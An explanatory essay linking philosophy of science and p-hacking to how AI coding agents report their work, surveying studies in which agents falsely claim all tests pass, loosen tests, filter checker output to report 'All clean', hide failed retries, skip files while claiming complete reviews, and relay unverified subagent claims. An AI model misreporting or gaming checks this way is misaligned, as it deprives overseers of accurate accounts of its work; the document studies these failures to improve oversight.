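Philosophers have long argued about how much such explanations are worth. A theory accommodates an observation if somebody used that observation to build the theory, and predicts it otherwise. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, show that the difference matters only sometimes. If Joe says the lottery is rigged in Mary's favour before she wins it, he probably knows something, but if he says so only afterwards, he sounds like a bad loser. However, if a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, the result supports the hypothesis that the coin is fair equally well whether somebody proposed that hypothesis before or after the tosses.

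Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the method does nothing to prevent overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory from all of it, while Penny builds hers from the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's predictions give her theory no advantage if the two theories are identical, or if a reader can examine both and compare how well each balances fit against simplicity. But if the reader can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

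A programmer who reads and understands a patch can judge it directly, just as a reader who sees both theories can judge them directly. In the leap-year example, anyone who knows the calendar can see that `year == 2000` is the wrong condition, whether it was the agent's first attempt or its third. But a programmer who sees only "all tests pass" has to judge the patch by how the agent arrived at it.

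Explanations that contain an adjustable number deserve particular suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes the philosopher John Worrall's example of sodium light, which produces alternating bright and dark bands when it passes through two slits. A physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from the spacing of the bands, but only by assuming that light is a wave, so using the bands this way doesn't test that assumption. Similarly, an agent might adjust a rounding constant until an invoice total matches the one the test expects. If rounding was the problem, the agent has found the right constant. But the match is no evidence that rounding was the problem, because some constant would have produced it whatever the cause.

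An explanation becomes evidence when it implies something true that the agent didn't use to construct it. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted, and some later proposed that an unseen planet was pulling it off course. Gershman (2019) calls this a classic ad hoc hypothesis, because astronomers designed it to rescue the theory. But observers could also use it to work out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. By contrast, when believers in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, learned that some materials gain weight as they burn, they proposed that phlogiston weighs less than nothing. This fitted the observation but conflicted with everything else they knew about matter.

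The explanation about simultaneous writes can be tested in the same way as the one about Neptune. If it is right, the failure should disappear when the two parts of the program run one after the other, and become much more frequent when someone adds a delay in the middle of each write. Results that match both predictions give the programmer real support for the agent's patch, but only if the agent reports every such experiment it ran, since it could otherwise try several and mention only the one that agreed.

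Agents often don't test their diagnoses. In the *FEATUREARC* experiment, they usually blamed a failing test on something other than their latest change without running the test on the code from before that change. The debugging defence therefore applies only if an agent has tested its diagnosis, not merely written it down.

It also matters if an agent fits a diagnosis to the results afterwards and presents it as the one it started with. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus quote a philosopher who regarded lying about whether one had predicted a result as "akin to fabricating experimental results". They note that the comparison makes sense only if fitting a hypothesis to a known result supports it less than predicting the result would.

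### Checks that no wrong answer can pass

Mayo argues that using the same data to build and support a hypothesis is a fault only if the procedure could easily have produced a false hypothesis. A hypothesis passes what Mayo calls a severe test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have shown a worse fit had the hypothesis been false.

Hitchcock and Sober challenged this criterion with the example of Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape measure and concludes that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. She built the hypothesis from the measurement, so it was bound to fit. Mayo replies that Hitchcock and Sober conflate the probability that a procedure produces a hypothesis that fits the data with the probability that it produces a false one. For Marsha, the first is close to 100%, but the second is tiny because she measures reliably.

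The same distinction applies to an agent that retries until it passes. The objection to such an agent is that its result may often be wrong, not that it is almost certain to deliver one eventually.

In the limiting case, a false hypothesis could not have passed at all, and Mayo says that the inference is then fully warranted, without threat of error. Proof checkers come close to this ideal, so the comparison with p-hacking fails completely for them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, a proof that passes after an agent's ten thousand unrecorded failures is as valid as one that passes on the first try.

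But the guarantee covers only the statement the checker received, and an agent might change that statement as it works. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a function sorts a list. After many failures, the agent proves only that the function's output is always in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets that condition, because the agent has left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The agent could also add an assumption that can never be true, from which any conclusion follows.

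A reader can catch either change by comparing the final statement and its assumptions with the original request, without knowing about the failed attempts. Those attempts matter if the claim is about the agent. If someone gives an agent a thousand problems and publishes its one successful proof, the theorem is real, but readers can't tell from the proof alone how often the agent succeeds.

### Error rates, stated and unknown

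Most checks on an agent's work are far less reliable than a proof checker, and their reliability is harder to quantify than a significance test's. A reader who learns that a researcher ran eleven tests can demand a stricter threshold, because each test is supposed to have a 5% error rate. When an agent tries eleven patches, the programmer usually doesn't know how often the check passes a wrong patch. If all eleven patches were wrong, the chance that at least one would pass is 10% if the check passes 1% of wrong patches, but 98% if it passes 30%.

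The false pass rate also depends on which wrong patches an agent tends to write, not just on the test suite. Most tests give the same result every time on the same code, so a particular wrong patch either always passes or always fails. The rate therefore changes when the programmer switches agents, and it can rise during a single task as the agent learns what the tests check. In this respect, a count of attempts is less useful to a programmer than a count of analyses is to a statistician.

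But the statistician's 5% describes only random sampling error, and it assumes that the statistical model is adequate, as the psychologist Mark Rubin stresses in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2024). (A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis.) The 5% leaves out poor measures, badly chosen samples and misread theories, which nobody can quantify. Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, disagreed about whether trading volume had risen or fallen because some measured it in dollars and others in shares, and a stricter threshold would not have settled the disagreement. For most real analyses, then, the overall chance of a misleading result is unknown, as is a test suite's false pass rate.

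### Nine heads and three tails

Statisticians also disagree about whether retries should count against a result when the researcher reports every one of them. The dispute is about stopping rules, which determine when a researcher stops collecting data. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard example, in which somebody tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin is biased towards heads.

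If the plan was to toss it twelve times, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives nine or more heads in twelve tosses. There are 4,096 equally likely sequences, and 299 of them qualify:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.073

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the surprising thing is how long that took. The p-value is now the probability of needing twelve tosses or more, which happens when the first eleven contain at most two tails:

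(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 ≈ 0.033

The same coin tosses can be statistically significant under one plan for when to stop and not under another. A University of Bristol statistics exercise parodies this with a Dr Bloggs, who gets a publishable p-value once his statistician accounts for his plan to stop at the third tail.

Many Bayesians think this shows that p-values are defective. They follow the likelihood principle, which *The likelihood principle*, a chapter of an econometrics guide, illustrates with the same coin. According to this principle, all the evidence an experiment provides is in the likelihood function, meaning the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. If θ is the coin's probability of landing heads, the two plans give these functions:

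- Twelve tosses planned: 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³
- Stop at the third tail: 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The probabilities of the data under the two plans differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when anyone compares two values of θ. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable if the coin lands heads 75% of the time as if it is fair. The plan therefore doesn't change what the tosses show about the coin. Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* quotes the philosophers Howson and Urbach, who go further and write that judgments of significance "carry no inductive meaning at all".

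Mayo and other "error statisticians" reply that a stopping rule can change how easily a test misleads. Suppose a researcher is measuring a quantity whose true value is zero and keeps adding observations until the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With normally distributed data, this is certain to happen eventually. The published interval would appear to have a 5% chance of missing the true value, although the procedure guaranteed that it would miss. Critics sometimes complain that taking the stopping rule into account makes evidence depend on the researcher's private intentions. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, answers that stopping rules make "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test".

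Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, describes followers of the likelihood principle and error statisticians as apparently deadlocked. They would disagree even about an agent's complete log. If the log shows that a patch failed twice and then passed, a follower of the likelihood principle needs only those three results. An error statistician would also ask whether the agent had planned three runs or would have continued until it got a pass.

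### Hidden results are missing data

Neither side supports an agent that conceals its failed attempts, because the reader is then missing some of the data. In the coin example, the reader sees all twelve tosses and is missing only the plan.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times in each of twenty sessions, picks a session with at least nine heads, and reports, "I tossed the coin twelve times and got nine heads or more." The reader wants to know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time.

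| How the report came about | Chance of such a report if the coin is fair | Chance if it lands heads 75% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was only one session | 7.3% | 65% | 8.9 |
| The person chose from twenty sessions | 78% | Almost 100% | 1.3 |

The report is good evidence of bias if there was only one session, but almost no evidence if there were twenty. A Bayesian who assumes one session when there were twenty will greatly overestimate the evidence for bias. The likelihood principle does not justify that assumption, because it applies to all the data and the report leaves out 228 of the 240 tosses. The Bayesian must calculate the probability of receiving this report, which requires a model of how the person chose what to report. If the person published all 240 tosses, a Bayesian could again count heads and tails and ignore the reason for stopping.

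Hitzig and Stegenga apply similar reasoning to a drug trial. One scientist finds that a drug doesn't prevent heart attacks in the whole sample, in either sex, or in the young or the old, but then finds a benefit among young men. Another scientist plans a trial on young men only and gets the same numbers. Bayesians measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than it was overall. A benefit in one of several subgroups was fairly likely from the start, so finding one supports the drug less than the planned result does.

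They add that p-hacking can also make the evidence more probable if the hypothesis is true, so it doesn't always weaken support. In the coin example both probabilities rise, but the one for the fair coin rises far more. Their more lenient conclusion also assumes that readers know everything the scientist did, which is rarely true when an agent did the work. They deliberately set selective reporting aside.

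### Analyses that nobody ran

Publishing every attempt would solve the problem of missing data, but Gelman doubts that it would be enough to make a p-value valid. He sat on the committee behind the American Statistical Association's statement, which requires researchers to disclose at least how many analyses they ran and which ones. In a comment published alongside it, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), he agrees with this requirement but calls it insufficient. A valid p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done had the data been different, including how they would have coded the data and whom they would have excluded, and he suggested adding this to the statement. By this standard, even a complete log showing only one analysis would not be enough to establish that a p-value is valid.

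Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, accepts that unperformed analyses can matter but objects that Gelman and Loken's argument covers very different cases. Some choices follow a rule that ignores the result, and Rubin calls these result-neutral. For example, a researcher comparing the self-esteem of men and women might decide to transform the scores whenever their distribution is lopsided. Such choices create a fixed number of possible tests, so the researcher can tighten the significance threshold to match. P-hacking is result-biased, because the researcher keeps testing until something is significant. No adjustment can correct for it, since nobody can say how many tests it would take to reach significance in another sample.

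Rubin also argues that registering an if-then rule in advance doesn't remove the fork, because different samples would still lead to different tests. Rubin's more fundamental objection is that tests nobody ran matter only to a researcher who interprets p-values through an imaginary long run of repeated studies, as Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson did. A researcher who follows Ronald Fisher or uses Bayesian methods needs to consider only the analyses of the data at hand.

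The distinction between neutral and biased choices is sound, but it conflicts with one of Rubin's numbers. According to Rubin, three result-neutral choices create eight possible tests and raise the false positive rate from 5% to 34%. The 34% is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant, but this researcher runs only one of the eight on any sample. Suppose the scores are lopsided in 30% of samples, for reasons unrelated to the gap between men and women. The researcher gets a false positive in 5% of those samples and 5% of the rest, so the overall rate is still 5%. The rate rises only if the choice is related to the result, for example because a few extreme scores both distort the distribution and widen the gap.

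The suggested change in statistical methods doesn't help with hidden results either, as the twenty coin sessions show. In his comment, Gelman warns more broadly that people can twist Bayes factors and cross-validation just as they twist p-values.

By 2024, Rubin had gone further, arguing that even p-hacking doesn't usually inflate the error rate that matters. In Simmons and colleagues' song study, the difference in age was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father. Rubin points out that a test that always includes this adjustment still gives a false positive 5% of the time, whether or not the researcher also ran a test without it. But the theoretical conclusion goes wrong when selective reporting hides the contrary results.

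That is true of the test, but the reader sees the adjusted test only when it is the one that worked. Mayo would call the 5% the "computed" error rate and insist that the "actual" rate take the selection into account. Similarly, the test suite checked the agent's eleventh patch as strictly as the first, but the programmer is looking at the eleventh because it passed. In practice, Mayo and Rubin differ little in their advice on disclosure, since Rubin also recommends open data and reports that cover many possible analyses.

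Gelman's demand is easier to meet for agents than for people, because an agent can repeatedly start afresh on altered data, whereas a researcher can't be made to forget the original dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues used this method to measure whether an agent's choices depended on its results. An investigator can therefore observe, at least approximately, which analyses an agent would have run on different data.

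### When an undisclosed retry weakens a result

A hidden result weakens a claim if that result was more likely to occur if the claim is false than if it is true. In the earlier example of a flaky test, sound code failed 10% of runs and buggy code failed 60%, so a hidden failure of the same patch cuts the odds that the patch is sound to a sixth of what the reader would otherwise believe. A hidden pass strengthens the claim. A failure caused by a mistyped command is equally likely whether or not the patch is sound, so leaving it out does no harm.

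Failures of earlier, different patches bear less directly on the claim. They weaken it if they suggest that the task is harder than the programmer thought, or if the agent used them to fit its patch to the tests.

Better evidence can make these failures irrelevant. If a proof checker has accepted a proof of the statement the user asked for, earlier failed proofs don't count against it, however many there were. If a programmer has confirmed the cause of a bug with a new experiment and understands why the patch fixes the bug, ten earlier failed patches give little reason to doubt this one.

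Hidden retries also reduce the value of results that involved no retry. Once a programmer knows that an agent retries until it passes and never reports its failures, the programmer can't tell a first-attempt pass from any other. In the 1,000-task example, confidence in a first-attempt pass would have to fall from 78% to the overall average of 54%.

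## What agents' final reports leave out

How much a programmer should discount an agent's passing results depends on what agents usually include in their final reports. Every report omits some details, most of which don't matter.

Suppose the agent with eleven patches was repairing a program that misreads dates. It read fourteen files, wrote ten patches that failed, and loosened one test it considered too strict. After the eleventh patch, it ran only the date tests. It then reported, "I fixed the date parser and ran the full test suite. Everything passes."

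The report's claim about the full test suite is false. The report also leaves out the ten failures and the loosened test, either of which would make a careful programmer look harder at the patch. Leaving out the fourteen files is harmless, because no programmer would trust the patch less for knowing about them.

A reader with the log can catch the false statement by looking for one command. The omissions are harder because nothing in the report points to them, so the reader has to read the whole log and decide which unmentioned events matter. Researchers have the same difficulty and have measured false statements much better than omissions.

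### One action in eleven

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured omission in the broadest sense. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They compared the agent's final message with the log of every command, file read and edit kept by the software around the agent.

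A language model split each message into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by file name or command where possible and by a model's judgment otherwise. The omission rate, the share of actions that no claim matched, averaged 90.6% over 5,115 sessions.

The omission rate depends heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however candid the agent is. If the agent in the example added "the first ten patches failed the date tests", the programmer would learn what matters most, but the sentence might well count as one claim and match one action. Leaving out ten file reads also raises the rate exactly as much as leaving out ten failed tests. The rate therefore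 doesn't measure how often agents hide failures. It also hardly distinguishes good sessions from bad ones, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false statements, but their method failed validation. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and a person then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The two agreed on only 56% of them. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the person accepted 36%. The researchers therefore treat the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support only as a lower bound. The same model supplied some of the matches behind the one-in-eleven figure, though they argue that its leniency could only make the reports look more complete than they were.

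The claims that the person checked include false statements. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text but never running them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log contains no push.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

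By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't settle it.

Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of claims go wrong using a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed. In another, a plugin passed an isolated startup test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Both agents had done real work and passed real tests, but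 they claimed more than those tests had shown.

Of the 339 claims, 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of these, an agent filtered the output of a code-checking tool so that only a summary line remained, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Such cases come closest to hiding a failure, and the count may miss some of them, because users can challenge only what they notice and are unlikely to notice a failed attempt that the report never mentions.

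Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. It lists the claims in a report, compares each with the log and gives evidence for its verdict. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
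| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Combined score for both kinds of claim (macro-F1) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The comparison may make FaithDetector look somewhat better than it is, because the same people labelled the claims and designed the detector, so it could repeat their mistakes. Even a perfect detector of this kind would accept "fixed, all tests pass" from an agent that hid ten failed attempts, since the statement is true. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave more out.

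### Reviews of files that agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted omissions and false statements separately. They gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

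The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate model then compared each report with the list of unread files. Among the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Models differed greatly in how they misled the reader:

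| Model | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews, 76% were misleading, compared with 59% of Claude Opus 5's. Grok-4.6 usually left the gap out instead of denying it, so counting only false statements would make it look far more honest than Opus 5.

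Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to measure the consequences of these gaps. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that did not mention a gap in their reports missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

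Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not a rate for ordinary work. An unread file also differs from a failed patch because the agent skipped the work rather than obtaining an unfavourable result.

### Four agents with little to misreport

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found far fewer misleading reports. Four coding agents worked on small web applications, and Dhuri compared their final messages with the results of tests that the agents couldn't see. Dhuri counted an overclaim when an agent reported the task complete but fewer than half of those tests passed. There were 13 confirmed overclaims in 684 steps, where a step is one assignment that ends in a report.

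Eleven of the 13 steps came from Codex, when its project included a page of general coding rules. One rule required callers to supply a special key for operations such as payments, so that repeating a request by accident would have no further effect. Codex applied this rule to features where the task didn't call for it. Its own tests supplied the key and passed, but the hidden tests failed without it. These steps came from only four projects, because later steps inherited the mistake.

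The total is low partly because the agents rarely failed. Without the page of rules, they passed about 98% of the hidden tests, so they seldom had a failure to misreport. With the rules, Codex passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in 12 steps and reported completion in 11 of them. Smyth and colleagues similarly found that most reports were misleading once an agent had fallen short.

But the two groups of agents differed in what they could have known. Codex had no sign that anything was wrong when it truthfully reported that its own tests passed. The reviewing agents could have learned from their own records which files they had never opened.

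### Evidence about failed attempts

None of the four studies above measured undisclosed retries directly. To do so, a study would take runs whose logs contain failed attempts and count how many of the final reports mention those attempts.

The closest evidence comes from InnovationEval, an evaluation of research agents. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this selection, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. When the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained, so the omission had concealed that most of it wasn't real.

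Two larger evaluations of research agents found frequent misreporting but did not separately count unreported failed attempts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 runs by eight models on research tasks. It found discrepancies between the report and the record of the run in 60.5% of runs, and overclaiming in 78.1%. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted research problems from 15 papers, and 15 of the 135 submissions misreported baseline results, the figures a new method has to improve on. Three open-weight models (models anyone can download) produced 12 of those 15.

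*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a counterexample, two projects in which investigators found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced every result in the paper. Such a script lets readers confirm the reported results, but it may omit experiments that the agent tried and dropped.

### What developers report about their own models

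When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Several of the 2026 cards discuss false or incomplete reports.

According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the card also includes problems Anthropic found when it reviewed 886 sessions of real internal work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that in those sessions Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

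The 4.6% also contrasts with Fable 5's results on the reviewing tasks, where 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. The two tests measured different behaviour, so the results don't contradict each other. But a low rate of dishonest summaries in a developer's test evidently doesn't guarantee candid reports on long, tedious work.

Progress has been uneven across models. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models." That finding was about cases where the model was told to assert things it knew were false, so it isn't direct evidence about reports written without such pressure. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which Smyth and colleagues quote, lists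 "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

### Why reports leave things out

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, an agent that confidently describes unfinished work can score higher than one that admits the gap. Smyth and colleagues add that training could teach agents to overclaim even if the grader is accurate. On easy tasks, an agent finishes the work and reports that it has, so training never separates finishing from claiming to finish. Harder tasks take much more effort to finish, but claiming to have finished them is still easy.

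Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict the output of commands. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' admissions of failure were unstable under reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. One failed attempt ended with an expression that equaled 22 instead of the target, and the model neither admitted failure nor claimed success. But admitting that a final answer is wrong is different from reporting that ten earlier answers were wrong before the last one passed.

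No experiment described here has shown that this kind of training causes coding agents to leave failed attempts out of their reports. Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues both propose the link as a hypothesis, but neither group tested it. After the problems with o3, OpenAI tried to remedy misleading reports by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Perhaps learning to admit failure on impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that are merely tedious.

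Agents may also leave out failed attempts because they lose track of them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so in a long session the software around the agent may replace the early part of the record with a summary. If the summary contains only "tried several approaches; now working on time zones," the agent can't list its ten failed patches without going back to the log. An agent that takes over someone else's work in a new session also depends on such notes.

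This mechanism is plausible, but it can't explain most of the evidence above. Smyth and colleagues made sure all the files for each task fit in every model's context window. The InnovationEval agents knew they were selecting results.

Another experiment suggests that agents often have the information to report more honestly but don't use it unless prompted. In *MCAIR* (2026), Xu, Song and colleagues gave three small open models tasks that the models sometimes couldn't complete as instructed, for example because a file was missing. The researchers counted a report as faithful if the agent disclosed that it had used a different source, and as unfaithful if it presented the task as completed normally. They monitored the models' internal activity for signs of an unfaithful report and, when the estimated risk was high, told the agent to check its claims against its own history. This cut unfaithful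 reports by 40.6% on average, though larger models may respond differently.

An agent may also write its report partly from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each report with the order in the plan and in the log. Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. This could explain why reports omit detours and failed attempts, which aren't part of a plan. The evidence is only a correlation, and it rests on a coarse comparison that sorts every action into one of six types. It also doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the outcome.

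Failures can also disappear when an agent delegates. A main agent often assigns parts of a task to subagents and receives only a short account from each. If a subagent tries five analyses and reports only one, the main agent may unknowingly pass that selective account on to the user, which is a small version of the file-drawer problem.

Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest. Delegation helped agents cover more files. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, it raised the share that were misleading for the Claude models and did not significantly lower it for the GPT models, where nearly all were misleading either way. These results show that delegation doesn't prevent misleading reports, but they don't show whether the main agent was told about its subagents'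 failures. Delegation also changed which reviews stayed incomplete, so the comparison may involve harder cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides better evidence that errors can pass through this route. It acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them," a line that Smyth and colleagues quote. A main agent can also stop such errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been explicitly told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

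## Recording attempts and adjusting for their number

Agents often leave failed attempts out of their reports, so readers need a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A count of test runs helps, but it doesn't show what changed between runs. One agent might run the tests eleven times on eleven separate patches, while another runs them eleven times on two patches and edits a test along the way.

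### What a useful record contains

The table lists what a reader needs to know, using the agent that repaired the date parser as the example.

| What to record | Entry for the date parser | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of a check, with its result | Patches 1 to 10 failed the date tests; patch 11 passed | Without the failures, the reader assumes a first-attempt pass |
| What changed between runs | A new patch each time, with no reruns | Rerunning one patch until it passes weakens a pass more than writing a new patch does |
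| Changes to the check itself | The agent loosened one test before patch 9 | Results from before and after the change aren't comparable |
| Why the agent dropped each attempt | Patches 1 to 10 each failed at least one date test | An unwelcome result counts against the claim, but a mistyped command doesn't |
| Attempts by parallel agents or in earlier sessions | None | Five agents with one attempt each have as many chances as one agent with five |

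Most of this fits into a short final report:

> The date parser now passes the date tests, but I haven't run the full test suite. This is my eleventh patch, and the first ten each failed at least one date test. Before the ninth, I loosened a test that I thought was too strict, and the final patch still fails the original version of that test. No other agent or earlier session worked on this bug. The log lists every run.

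A programmer who reads this will probably look at the loosened test first, because the patch would have failed without that change. The agent never ran the first eight patches against the loosened test, so one of them might have passed it too.

Requiring a count also makes omissions easier to catch. A detector of false claims, like the one Yang and colleagues built, can't catch a failure that a report leaves out. But if every report has to state how many patches the agent tested, the agent can hide failures only by giving a false number, which software can check against the log.

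In data analysis, the reasons for dropping an attempt matter more than they do in debugging. An agent might drop one model because the software couldn't fit it and another because the effect came out in the wrong direction. Reasons are also more informative if the agent writes them down before it sees the next result. In their persona experiment, Miao and colleagues required the agent to explain what it would change and why before each new round.

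An agent that keeps its own record can forget entries or leave them out, so it is safer for the surrounding software to keep it. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built such a system for agents that search for profitable trading strategies. The agent assembles each strategy from approved parts instead of writing code, and can test it only through a single function, which adds every result to a ledger. The software also saves the model's name, the versions of the code and its components, a fingerprint of the data, and each step of the search. It rejects invalid strategies before testing them, so they don't count as attempts.

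In a later version, an automatic auditor recalculates every decision from the recorded scores and requires an exact match. This catches records that someone has altered inconsistently, but not tests that were never entered in the ledger.

### Dividing the threshold by the count

A programmer who doesn't know the false pass rate can't turn the number of attempts behind a patch into the probability that the patch is correct, but can still use that number to decide which patches need a closer reading or more tests.

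A significance test has a known error rate, so a reader can use the count to calculate a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. For twenty analyses, that gives

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If a researcher runs twenty analyses and reports only the best one, with p = 0.03, the usual threshold of 0.05 drops to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the result is far from significant. Equivalently, the researcher can multiply the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.03 × 20 = 0.60, and compare that with 0.05.

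The correction works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of twenty tests has a 0.25% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This limit holds however the tests are related. If they are independent, the actual chance is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly stricter than it needs to be.

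Dividing the significance threshold by the number of analyses is too strict when the analyses overlap. In the extreme case, an agent runs the same analysis twenty times under different names. That is only one test, so a threshold of 0.0025 gives a false positive rate of 0.25% rather than the intended 5%. Partial overlap has a milder effect. Simmons and colleagues simulated three overlapping tests with a threshold of 0.01 each. Adding the three chances gives a limit of 3%, but the simulated false positive rate was 2.2%.

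An overly strict threshold also rejects real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at p < 0.05 has only a 41% chance at p < 0.0025. If the twenty analyses were mostly variations on one model, a reader who applies the stricter threshold loses about half of the true discoveries, even though the risk of a false positive was smaller than that threshold is meant to guard against.

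The count must also include every analysis that influenced the choice, or the correction will fail, as it did for Gunsilius and colleagues' agents.

### Discounting the best of many strategies

Investors have worried about this problem for years, because a computer can try thousands of trading strategies on old prices and someone will want to sell the one that did best. *Backtesting*, an article on evaluating such strategies, describes a researcher who tries 100 variables to find one that explains the data. A Bonferroni correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100 and require p < 0.0005, but trading strategies tend to overlap heavily, and their returns don't follow the bell curve that simple tests assume.

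*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction to the Sharpe ratio for cases where someone tries many investment strategies and reports only the best. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return, usually minus that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A higher ratio means more profit for the same fluctuation.

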